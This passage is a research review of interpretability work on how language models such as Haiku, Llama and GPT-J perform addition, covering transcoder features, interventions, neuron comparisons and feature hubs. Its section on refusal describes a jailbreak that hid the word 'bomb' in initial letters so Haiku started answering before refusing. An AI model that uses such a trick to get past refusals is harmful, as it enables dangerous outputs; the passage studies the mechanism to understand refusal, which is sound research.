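The constraint holds for any unit that sums its inputs and then applies a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues say that both the CLT and the models they studied use such units. The Llama and Gemma models that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined instead have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. The proof doesn't cover such products, so a transcoder for these models could need a lookup step that the MLP it imitates doesn't need.

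### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=" in Haiku shows all three types. On the tokens "36" and "59", features represent each number's last digit, its exact value and its approximate size. The feature for a last digit of 6 is also active on the words "six" and "June". Attention carries this information along two kinds of path to the "=" token, where most of the computation happens.

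The last-digit path is exact:

1. The feature for a number ending in 9, on "59", activates an operand feature on "=" for adding a number ending in 9.
2. This feature and the last digit of 36 together activate the lookup-table feature for 6+9.
3. The 6+9 feature activates a sum feature for totals ending in 5.

The magnitude path is approximate:

1. Features for the rough size of 59 activate an operand feature for adding something near 57.
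2. This contributes to a lookup-table feature for a number near 36 plus a number near 60.
3. That feature activates a sum feature for totals near 92.

A coarser path runs in parallel with the second one and includes a lookup-table feature for adding a number near 40 to a number near 50. The numbers in these labels don't quite match because each is only the rough centre of a fuzzy range.

Neither path alone determines the answer, because twenty possible totals end in 5 and several are close to 92. Together they leave 95 as the only good candidate, since it is three away from 92 and the next nearest number ending in 5, 85, is seven away. The two paths meet in features for totals ending in 95, which promote "95" as the next token. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

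Schoolchildren learn to add the last digits, write down the 5 and carry the 1 into the tens column. The magnitude path estimates the size of the whole total, so no carrying step is needed, and the graph contains none. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku how it had got its answer, and it described the school method, including the carried 1. They also traced the answer "95" in this longer exchange and found the same operand, lookup-table and sum features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

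An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the model. The team tested this graph's predictions by suppressing features on each path, and the results were largely consistent with them.

### The same connections in other problems

To see whether the same connections serve other sums, Ameisen and colleagues took the features from the 36+59 graph and used the virtual weights to look up what else they connect to among the addition features in Haiku:

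- The sum feature for totals ending in 5 receives input from other lookup-table features, including those for 7+8 and 1+4.
- The 6+9 feature also feeds sum features for totals ending in 15, 25, 35, 55 and 65.
- The operand feature for adding a number ending in 9 also feeds other lookup-table features that involve a 9, such as 9+9, 0+9, 1+9 and 2+9.
- The lookup-table feature for a number near 36 plus a number near 60 receives input from an operand feature for adding something near 62, as well as from the one near 57.

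The first of these is the general rule behind the last-digit path. Five unordered pairs of digits have a sum ending in 5: 0+5, 1+4, 2+3, 6+9 and 7+8. A sum feature that takes input from a lookup-table feature for each pair will be active whenever any of the pairs occurs. This is the two-step solution that the parallelogram constraint requires. On any one prompt, only the lookup-table feature for the matching pair is active, so an attribution graph shows only that feature's connection to the sum feature.

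When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the 6+9 feature also pushes up the sum feature for totals ending in 25, because the weight between them is fixed. That sum feature stays inactive, presumably because it also needs support from magnitude features, which here indicate a total in the nineties. The attribution graph for 36+59 therefore omits this connection. On 16+9, the magnitude features would indicate a total in the twenties, and the same connection would help produce the answer.

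Across all 10,000 problems, operand features feed lookup-table features, which feed sum features, which promote the answer. Some features also take shortcuts. The 6+9 feature raises the logits of numbers ending in 5 without going through a sum feature, and low-precision features directly promote every output in their range. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the models combine many partial rules rather than following a single procedure step by step.

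This agrees with Nikankin and colleagues, who had already found neurons that depend on one number and neurons that promote a range of results. The virtual weights also show the order in which the rules build on one another, so Ameisen and colleagues call the result a "graph of heuristics". Their features may even correspond to individual neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the transcoder features most important for addition in open models mostly match single neurons with similar operand plots. Other researchers describe addition in terms of periodic waves, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

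### Haiku and the smaller model

18L has families of features similar to Haiku's, and its attribution graph for 36+59 has the same overall structure, but its features are less precise. It is also less accurate. Haiku's most likely next token was correct on all 10,000 prompts, while 18L's was correct on 98.6%.

The team suggests that the less precise features may explain the lower accuracy. This is plausible, since a blurred magnitude estimate could lead the model to answer 85 or 105 instead of 95. But they didn't report whether 18L's mistakes occur where its operand plots are most blurred, which would test this directly. The models also have separate CLTs with different numbers of features, so some of the blur could come from the CLTs rather than the models.

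Two models of different sizes learned the same types of feature, which is better evidence that the pattern is general than a result from one model would be. The evidence is still limited, because one company trained both models and the same team trained both CLTs with the same method. The similarity also matters to anyone who explores the published graph, because the clean examples in the paper come from Haiku and the 2,931 features come from the less precise 18L.

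### Why this graph was readable

Ameisen and colleagues report that most edges in the addition graph make sense given what the two connected features detect, but that they found global connections in general mostly hard to understand. Both sets of virtual weights come from the same formula, so the difference must come from which features were chosen and what the researchers knew about them.

The narrow domain is part of the explanation, because keeping only features that are active on addition prompts removes most interference weights. When the team traced a sample of addition features into the rest of the 18L graph, many of the strongest positive weights led to features that were never active on the same token as the addition feature in the team's data.

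The filter is crude, though, because it would pass both the 6+9 feature and a sum feature for totals ending in 4, although no problem should activate both. A strong positive weight between them would be as useless as one connecting either to a chemistry feature. In the addition graph, a reader can spot the mistake at once because the operand plots are exact. Every square where the 6+9 feature should be active lies on a diagonal for totals ending in 5, not 4. For most features in a language model, nobody has a complete description to check a connection against.

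Addition also suits virtual weights because, once attention has moved the two numbers to the "=" token, all the remaining steps happen on that token, where virtual weights apply. The graph therefore omits only the initial attention step.

"Most edges" is the team's own judgement. They didn't report how many edges they examined, what proportion they could interpret, or how strong an edge had to be to count. An edge can also look sensible without affecting the model's answers, and only an intervention can show whether it does affect them.

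### Mistakes in labelling the features

The team had also tried to label the addition features in the usual way, by reading the texts that activated them most strongly. The operand plots showed that many of these labels were wrong.

The researchers mistook the 6+9 feature for a sum feature. This was a reasonable guess, because in the texts they read, the token after the feature's activation tended to be a number ending in 5. But a feature for sums ending in 5 would also be active on 7+8 and 1+4, and this one was not. If the error had stood, the connection from the 6+9 feature to the real sum feature would have looked like a link between two copies of the same feature, and their account would have left out the lookup step.

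The researchers also had trouble telling apart low-precision features of different widths. In other cases, they couldn't decide whether a feature was limited to certain inputs or only seemed to be because those inputs were common in the data. Dunefsky and colleagues had a similar problem in GPT-2, where they often misjudged how broad a feature was.

For addition, the operand plots could expose the errors. Most other subjects have no equivalent. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of features related to refusing a request, which may come in dozens of slightly different grades. They suspect that a single label such as "harmful request" often covers features with distinct roles at different depths of the model. If so, the labels in a graph of those features could hide steps as orderly as the ones in addition.

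## Tests of the addition account by intervention and on other models

The addition graph is made of transcoder features, so its weights could describe a neat way of adding that the model doesn't use. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features inside Haiku and checking whether its answer changed as the graph predicts. Other researchers have studied addition in open models without using transcoders. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

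### Steering the sum 36+59

For each group of similar features in the graph for 36+59, the team set the activations to the negative of their normal values. They calculated what the MLPs would then add to the residual stream over a chosen range of layers, fixed the MLP outputs at those values, and ran Haiku's remaining layers as usual. They kept attention patterns as they were on the unchanged prompt.

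The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the total, so damaging one should leave the others working. When the team suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the 6+9 lookup-table features weakened, as did the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95. The features for a total near 92 stayed mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. But suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 produced 91, whereas by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The safer conclusion is that each intervention changed the last digit but not the tens digit.

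In the reverse experiment, suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the low-precision lookup-table features and the features for a total near 92, but not the last-digit path. Suppressing features further along the paths made Haiku's answer less precise. With the 6+9 features suppressed, its probability spread over a range of about five numbers. With the features for totals ending in 95 suppressed, it spread over a wider range, possibly because the features for totals near 92 were still active.

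These results are better evidence for the direction of each influence than for its size. Across their experiments, the team often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed the output too little, and they suspect this is because their features capture each mechanism only partly. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. This experiment covered a single sum, so it could not test connections that matter only for other sums, such as the one from the 6+9 feature to totals ending in 25.

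### Effects that the set-up guarantees

Some of these results were almost certain to agree with the graph, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. Suppose feature A feeds feature B with a fixed weight of 3, and an intervention moves A's activation from 2 to −2. If attention is frozen and the outputs of the MLPs in between cannot change, B's pre-activation must fall by 4 × 3 = 12. The intervention enforces both conditions when its range of layers extends to the layer where B reads its input. B's pre-activation then falls whether or not the language model uses the connection.

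Only the effects downstream of B test the model. Suppose B excites a third feature, C, which promotes a token. Suppressing A lowers B automatically, but C falls only if the model's own MLPs respond to the changed residual stream as the transcoder predicts.

In the 36+59 experiment, the weakening of the 6+9 features after the loss of the 6 is weak evidence for the addition account. The weakening of the sum features and the change from 95 to 98 are better evidence, because they depend on what Haiku's own MLPs did after the intervention. The survival of the features for a total near 92 is also good evidence, because the intervention could have disturbed them through routes missing from the graph.

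### How closely the replacement model follows the original

Ameisen and colleagues also used 18L to measure more generally how closely the replacement model's responses to changes match the original model's. They used the version fitted to a single prompt, whose correction terms make it identical to the original before any change. They made the same change in both models, such as altering an early feature, and compared how activations in later layers changed.

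One layer after the change, the two movements had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The detailed results for the largest CLT show cosine similarities from about 0.6 to 0.8. Agreement worsened from layer to layer as the direction drifted gradually, and the size could become badly wrong, especially with larger CLTs. The team suspects that the errors in size arise because the fitted replacement model leaves out the rescaling of the residual stream, which in the original model responds to the change. Ordinary transcoders did about as well as the CLT on direction.

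In a separate check on 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the attribution graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Part of that agreement presumably comes from direct effects that the set-up guarantees.

The addition paths run through several steps, so errors can build up along them. The interventions on 36+59 could still succeed because they tested only whether whole groups of features rose or fell. A finer prediction, such as how much the features for totals ending in 95 should weaken when one particular 6+9 feature weakens, would be much less reliable.

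### Right outputs by the wrong route

A transcoder can also match a model's outputs by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a minimal example. The original network computes the absolute value of every number in a list, with two neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists recovers these neurons. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds specifically to this list and outputs the answer for all three places at once, although the original network has no such unit. The extra feature lowers the sparsity penalty because one feature is active instead of three. In this example, Olah could remove the false feature by also training the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian, which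 measures how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.

The cut-off for the published addition graph would exclude a false feature for a single common sum, but not a shortcut that covers many problems.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examined a toy network that computes a logical function by a known method, and found that a CLT can also misrepresent a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations. Suppose a network first computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and then whether both are true. If each letter is either 0 or 1, only four of the 16 possible inputs satisfy the final condition. A CLT can assign each of the four a first-layer feature that writes the final answer directly to the second layer's output. The CLT's output is then correct on every input, but its graph lacks the intermediate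 step.

The usual sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on an active feature depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, so the penalty is smaller for one feature that writes to four layers than for four features that write to one layer each.

Olah notes that a transcoder has to reproduce the model's actual state after every layer, and that two procedures that agree after every step are likely to be similar. This argument is weaker for CLTs, because a CLT can reproduce a late layer's output using features from much earlier layers. The addition graph is supposed to describe the model's steps, so a shortcut would be a flaw even if it gave the right output for every input, though it would be acceptable in a tool for predicting outputs.

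The same paper also reports that CLTs and ordinary transcoders sometimes imply sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models. Nobody knows the true circuit in those cases, so the ordinary transcoder could be the one that is wrong. Shabalin and Piotrowski report preliminary evidence against the CLTs. In two open CLTs, for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, features that wrote more to later layers resembled single neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

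For addition, the parallelogram constraint gives some protection because it forces the CLT to include something like a lookup step, but the CLT could still merge several of Haiku's steps into one lookup-table feature.

### The same rules in single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues found the rules in the addition graph without using a transcoder, which is evidence that the rules are not artifacts of the CLT. They found them in the neurons of two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. To locate the important neurons, they ran the model on one problem, replaced a neuron's activation with its value from another problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

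They tested each heuristic by switching off every neuron that implemented it and running the model on 100 problems that met the heuristic's condition and 100 that did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on the problems that met the condition, and generally fell less on the others. The model could still answer many of the affected problems because several heuristics support each answer. In a second test, the researchers switched off neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a given problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from other heuristics.

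Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had, on average, more matching heuristic neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. This is compatible with Ameisen and colleagues' suggestion that 18L adds less accurately than Haiku because its features are less precise.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) extended the neuron account to problems written in symbols, words and code. In three Llama models, the neurons' heuristics largely agreed across these forms, though less closely on division and when the comparison required exactly the same type of heuristic. The heuristics therefore seem to depend more on the numbers than on a particular notation such as "calc: 36+59=".

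The neuron and feature accounts involve the same kinds of rule but differ on how the rules fit together. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection. They noticed that neurons responding to only one of the numbers often write information for later layers instead of promoting answers, which is compatible with the chains in the feature graph. But their experiments removed neurons and measured accuracy, so the results don't confirm any particular link from one rule to the next.

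### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the residual stream represents a number a approximately as a mixture of nine quantities: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number *a* on a circle, and *a* goes round the circle once each time it increases by *T*. The circles and the straight line for *a* itself together form a "generalised helix".

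On such a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. With T = 10, each unit is worth 36 degrees. The number 36 sits at the position for 6, which is 216 degrees, and 59 sits at the position for 9, which is 324 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position for 5. A network can compute the new position from the old ones by multiplying cosines and sines:

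cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models do this on every circle, which is called the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a+b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits.

A test of the helix representation gave GPT-J a problem with a different first number, then replaced the residual stream at that number with the fitted helix for the original one. This raised the logit of the original answer by up to 7.21. Inserting the original activations raised it by 8.34, and a general statistical summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13. At the last token, the helix for a+b, with only nine parameters, fitted some layers better than a summary with 27 dimensions. The nine parameters therefore capture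 most of what GPT-J uses to add, although the general summary did better on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

Much of this agrees with the feature graph. The circle with a period of 10 represents the last digit, and the straight line and the circle with a period of 100 represent the size of the number. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the same method, and some of their operand plots resemble those of the neurons to which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves.

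The accounts differ on features that depend on how a number is written. Haiku has features for totals that start with 9 or with 95, which a few waves cannot describe. Nikankin and colleagues also regard wave-like features as only part of the mechanism. However, Ameisen and colleagues accept that some of their less important, roughly periodic features may be artefacts of the CLT splitting a periodic representation into pieces.

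A single set of units could implement both a lookup table and a rotation. Each unit could respond to certain pairs of numbers and output a small vector, with the vectors of all active units adding up to one that points at the correct digit on a circle. An analyst would then see a table entry when looking at one unit and a rotation when looking at the total.

### Neurons and transcoder features in Llama 3.1 8B

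Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that behave this way. To find where the residual stream carries the total, they trained a small set of directions until copying them from one problem to another also transferred the answer. The total appeared after the MLP in layer 18. They then selected the 28 neurons in that layer (about 0.2%) whose output lay largely along those directions.

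Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86%, and most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, every neuron writes a vector on the circle for that period, and the vectors add up to the position of the total.

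Some of the neurons also look like coarse lookup-table features. The group with a period of 2 has one neuron for adding an even number and an odd one, and another for adding two even numbers. The model uses the same 28 neurons to count forward in months. Removing only these two neurons on that task shifted its answers towards neighbouring months of the wrong parity. This resembles the blurring in Haiku when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the 6+9 features.

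Shabalin and Piotrowski used these results to check what transcoders find in the same layer. They examined three ordinary transcoders, not CLTs. One was their own and two were from LlamaScope, an openly available set. They selected features by Feucht and colleagues' rule for neurons, which requires the part of a unit's output vector along the directions for the total to be at least 0.4 times as long as the whole vector. This gave 50 features in their own transcoder, 48 in the smaller LlamaScope transcoder and 87 in the larger one. The features covered the same periods as the neurons.

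In 63 of the 87 features, the decoder vector closely matched the output of one of the 28 neurons, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The operand plots of these features resembled those of the matching neurons, with an average correlation of 0.78. There may be more than twice as many features as neurons partly because a neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, and a transcoder tends to learn one feature for each sign.

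The other 24 features matched less well, particularly in what they read from the residual stream. Only 10 of them were active on any addition problem, and none of those had a pattern close to any single neuron's. Only a weighted mixture of all 28 neurons predicted their patterns.

They then subtracted each group's contribution from the MLP's output and measured accuracy on addition:

| Change to layer 18 | Accuracy |
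|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| Set the 28 neurons to zero | 23.6% |
| Subtract all 87 features | 30.6% |
| Subtract the 63 closely matching features | 75.2% |
| Reverse the sign of those 63 features | 43.7% |
| Subtract the other 24 features | No noticeable effect |

Removing all 87 transcoder features did almost as much damage as removing the neurons, so the features carry nearly as much of the addition. The 24 weaker matches had no noticeable effect by themselves, even when the researchers subtracted four times their contribution. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that these weaker matches are artefacts of incomplete training.

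The table complicates that conclusion. If the 24 features contributed nothing, removing all 87 should have lowered accuracy to about 75%, the same as removing the 63, but it fell to 30.6%. If both figures refer to simple subtraction, the 24 weaker features must matter once the 63 stronger ones are gone. They may carry a redundant part of the neurons' output, which the model needs only when the main part is missing. Each of the 24 would then still be an artefact, since no part of the MLP corresponds to it, but their combined output would be real. The paper's main text attributes the fall to 30.6% to removing the features that match neurons, whereas its detailed account gives that figure for removing all 87.

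Evidence from another model supports the view that features unlike any neuron are poor evidence of mechanism. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of a transcoder with that of the MLP it imitates. The similarity was about 0.3 both for the whole transcoder and for its neuron-like features alone, but only 0.05 for the other features. Those other features help reproduce the MLP's output but do little to reproduce how that output responds to small changes in the input.

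The Llama comparison suggests that most of the addition features are parts of the model, but it covers only one layer, so it does not test the weights between features. It also suggests that those weights may be hard to interpret, because the 24 doubtful features write along the directions that carry the total. A later feature that reads the total would probably have sizeable virtual weights from them as well as from the other 63, so all 87 would look like inputs to the same calculation on a global graph.

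## Feature families, hubs and circuits reused across inputs

Outside arithmetic, researchers have no operand plots and rely more on their own feature labels, but they have still looked for larger structures in how features connect. In a family, many specific features feed a common target, as the lookup-table features for 6+9 and 7+8 feed the sum feature for totals ending in 5. A hub is a feature with far more strong connections than most. Researchers have also asked whether a model reuses the same circuit in quite different texts. They have good evidence of reuse and some evidence of families, but almost no evidence about hubs.

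### Specific harms and harmful requests

The best example of a feature family involves requests that Haiku refuses. Lindsey and colleagues began with an attribution graph for a request to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku refuses because mixing the two produces a toxic gas, but it will write an advertisement for either product alone. The researchers then started from a general feature for harmful requests in the global graph and followed its strongest connections in both directions.

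Many of the inputs to a general feature for harmful requests were features for specific harms, such as backdoors in computer hacking. The specific features are mostly active on ordinary documents, whereas the general ones are typically active in conversations where a user has asked for something harmful. The general feature in turn connected to refusal features in deeper layers.

As a check, the team built attribution graphs for 200 varied prompts from Sorry-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and they were also strongly connected to one another in the global graph. Their decoder vectors fell loosely into several groups, which suggests that refusal depends on more than a single yes-or-no test.

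Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning, which later made it an assistant, connected them to general features for harmful requests. They mention that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This is weak support, because assistant refusals are presumably rare in that text, and dictionaries learn few features for anything rare in their training data. Comparing the connections before and after fine-tuning would test the idea more directly.

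The family is also less certain than the addition graph. Lindsey and colleagues ranked connections by TWERA, which depends partly on co-activation. A feature for hacking and a feature for harmful requests will often be active together because many requests about hacking are harmful, and this raises the TWERA value of any positive weight between them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA can differ greatly from the original weights and depends on the dataset used to measure co-activation. The refusal study also gives examples of the inputs but does not count how many of the strongest inputs concern harm.

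Features on related subjects tend to have similar directions. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that sparse autoencoder features that occur together also cluster in space, far more than they would if their geometry were random. Features for mathematics and code, for example, form their own "lobe". If Haiku's harm features have similar decoder vectors, a target feature with a positive virtual weight from one of them will also have positive weights from many of the others. This may be how the model generalises from one harm to another, but it also means that fifty inputs to a harmful-request feature are not independent pieces of evidence.

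More direct evidence comes from an experiment on a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and began to answer before it refused. Just after it wrote "BOMB", its features for harmful requests were only weakly active. At that token, Lindsey and colleagues turned on a feature for making a bomb, setting it to ten times the activation it reached later in the answer. This activated the harmful-request features and could make Haiku refuse immediately. Turning on general features for the word "bomb" raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%.

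For at least one kind of harm, then, a specific feature drives the general ones in Haiku itself. But Haiku refused only when the team let attention patterns respond to the change, so virtual weights cannot explain the whole effect.

### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

A family is easiest to trace when its members share one general target, but sometimes no such target exists. Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. The features also became less general as the CLT grew. This is feature splitting, where a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. Each narrow feature may still mean something, such as a particular kind of context that calls for "during".

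Feature splitting makes it hard to follow one mechanism across prompts. For example, a feature for wars might promote "during" through one output feature, while a feature for seasons promotes it through another. Attribution graphs for a sentence about a war and a sentence about a summer would then end in different steps, and a researcher could not tell from the graphs alone whether the model had used one mechanism or two. In the global graph, the connection from the wars feature to its output feature would not show how the seasons feature promotes "during". Anthropic's team groups related features by hand to deal with this, which takes a lot of work and again depends on the labels.

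The refusal study may have the same bias, because averaging a feature's influence over 200 prompts favours features that are active on many of them. If a dozen narrow features shared one role, each would rank low, even if together they mattered as much as a general feature. Refusal in Haiku could therefore be split among more and narrower features than the several dozen ranked highest.

### Counts of hubs

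Nobody appears to have published a count of strong virtual weights per feature for a language model's transcoders, so whether the graphs of these weights have hubs is still unknown. Such a count could be useful in practice, since Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

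Deng and Jin come closest to counting hubs in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*. They tested whether 16,384 transcoder features per layer from two small Gemma 3 models form scale-free hubs, which neuroscientists have described in the cortex. In a scale-free network, most nodes have few connections and a few have very many. Deng and Jin connected features in the same layer according to their co-activation over a million tokens, but features in the same layer have no virtual weights between them. A hub in this network is a feature that is often active alongside others, and it could still have few strong virtual weights.

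The most thorough count comes from a biological model. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer that treats the genes active in a cell much as a language model treats words. Kendiukhov took all 4,065 sparse autoencoder features in layer 5 that were active often enough to test, set each one to zero in turn, ran the rest of the model on 20 cells, and recorded which features in layers 6, 11 and 17 changed. A change counted as a connection if it exceeded half a standard deviation and was consistent enough across cells.

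The analysis produced 1,393,850 connections, an average of 343 per feature, with a median of 284. Eight features had none, 72 (1.8%) had more than 1,000, and the most connected had 2,138. Kendiukhov compares this pattern to scale-free networks and concludes that a small number of hubs act as bottlenecks.

The figures do not support such a strong conclusion. The published counts for the top 20 features imply that the 72 largest together have only about 6 or 7% of all connections. That is more than an even share, but even the largest hub has only about six times the average number of connections. The threshold of 1,000 connections also depends on the experimental set-up. In an earlier experiment with 200 cells and twelve downstream layers, Kendiukhov found an average of 1,737 connections for 30 selected features, so a feature with 1,000 would have been below average.

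Eight of the top 20 hubs (40%) have no biological label, compared with about 46% of all the features Kendiukhov traced. The top hubs were therefore, if anything, slightly more likely than other features to have a label, although Kendiukhov stresses the unlabelled hubs and describes the graph as dominated by them.

Geneformer's connections also differ from virtual weights because they are measured by setting a feature to zero, which captures its total effect, including effects that pass through attention and other features. A feature that is active more often or more strongly is more likely to produce a measurable change. The study does not compare its distribution with the one that differences in activity alone would produce.

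### How geometry alone produces hubs

A skewed distribution of connections can arise without learning. *Mitigating dimensionality effects with robust graph constructions for testing* (2023) shows this with points drawn at random from a normal distribution. The paper links each point to its five nearest neighbours and counts the links at each point. As the number of dimensions rose from 5 to 10 to 50, a typical point kept about the same number of links, but the best-connected points gained many more.

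These hubs appear because the points are denser near the centre. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all points are about equally far apart, so a point slightly closer to the centre than the rest becomes the nearest neighbour of many. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) calls hubs that arise only in this way "nuisance hubs", since they need not be meaningfully close to their neighbours. *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, notes that the hubs disappear if the points are spread evenly over a sphere. More data does not remove them if the density is uneven.

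Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, found the same effect in language models. In six open models, Hu connected every pair of tokens whose input embeddings had a cosine similarity above a threshold. At the chosen thresholds, tokens had between 1.4 and 2.6 connections on average. The distribution had a heavy tail, in which the number of tokens with k connections fell roughly as k to the power −2.19, so tokens with twice as many connections were four to five times rarer. Network scientists often take such a pattern as a sign that new nodes tended to connect to nodes that already had many connections.

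Hu then built a null model, a comparison network made from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings, and set the threshold to give the same average number of connections. This network had a comparable heavy tail. The tail is therefore not evidence of any structure beyond the mean and covariance, although training produced those too.

The real networks were more fragmented than the random ones. Their largest connected cluster held 2 to 13% of the tokens, compared with 17 to 55% in the null model and 36 to 83% in a second null model that shuffled each embedding dimension separately. Variants of the same word, such as capitalised forms, caused part of the fragmentation, but the difference persisted when Hu merged them.

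The same study shows that even a real hub can be uninformative. In all six models, at least 99 of the 100 best-connected tokens contained no letter or digit. They were mostly brackets, semicolons and quotation marks joined to line breaks.

Geometry can also create hubs among virtual weights, which are inner products rather than distances. Suppose the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 target features have encoder vectors of length 1 in random directions. If a source's summed decoder vector also has length 1, its virtual weights will be centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.032. An analyst who counts weights beyond ±0.1 as strong will find about 16, since the cut-off is 3.2 standard deviations from zero. If the source's vector is twice as long, the cut-off is only 1.6 standard deviations from zero, and about 1,140 weights will count as strong. The second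 source would look like a hub only because its vector is longer, even though every direction is random.

Something similar could easily happen in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), where a feature's summed decoder vector can grow with each layer the feature writes to. Features in early layers also have more possible targets than features in late ones.

A convincing claim about hubs would need a comparison with a null model that keeps each feature's layer and vector lengths, as well as the mean and covariance of the vectors in each layer. An analyst could generate random vectors with these properties, adjust the cut-off to give the same total number of strong connections, and look for features with far more connections than the randomised graph produces. If the graph uses TWERA, the null model should also keep how often and how strongly each feature is active, because a feature that is active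 on most tokens will be active together with almost every other feature.

### Addition features in texts that are not sums

The evidence for reuse is stronger, partly because the addition features have exact descriptions. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's lookup-table feature for 6+9 activates on many texts that contain no written sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the latest had started at minute 6, so Haiku predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a business table in which costs rose by roughly $9,000 per row. The feature was active after an entry of $26,880, which was followed by $35,820.

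The 6+9 feature is also active in academic citations when the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. In "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995", for example, 36 is the volume of a journal that started in 1960, so the volume came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. In the attribution graph for this citation, five features that are also active in simple sums worked together with two groups of features about the journal. One group represented journals founded around 1960, and the other represented journals founded in years ending in 0.

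The team then suppressed the 6+9 feature in the citation, which had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year but affected the sum and output features enough to change the answer. When the team replaced it with the lookup-table feature for 9+9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9+9 ends in 8. The experiments on 36+59 had not always produced the expected digit. The citation result is good evidence that the connections from lookup-table features to sum features work in the same way in sums and in citations.

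It is unclear how selective the feature is. Lindsey and colleagues say that when it is active there is often a reason to expect a number ending in 5, but they do not report how often it is active without one. They also leave open how Haiku recognizes that a citation calls for addition and identifies the numbers to add. Those steps come before the addition circuit and presumably differ between kinds of text.

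A reused feature can also have an effect that doesn't help with the current prompt. Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and its features for 4+5 have two opposing effects. They promote the answer 9, as they would in a plain sum, and they also supply the 9 to later features that do the multiplication. Features that represent the type of expression favour the second effect. An analyst who saw only the strong connection from 4+5 to "say 9" would therefore misjudge what the 4+5 features do in this prompt.

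### The same features in other languages and for other names

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features that seemed to represent the problem independently of language. Of these, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) remained in all three attribution graphs after the team removed nodes with little influence. Only the second percentage accounts for what the features do, rather than just whether they are active.

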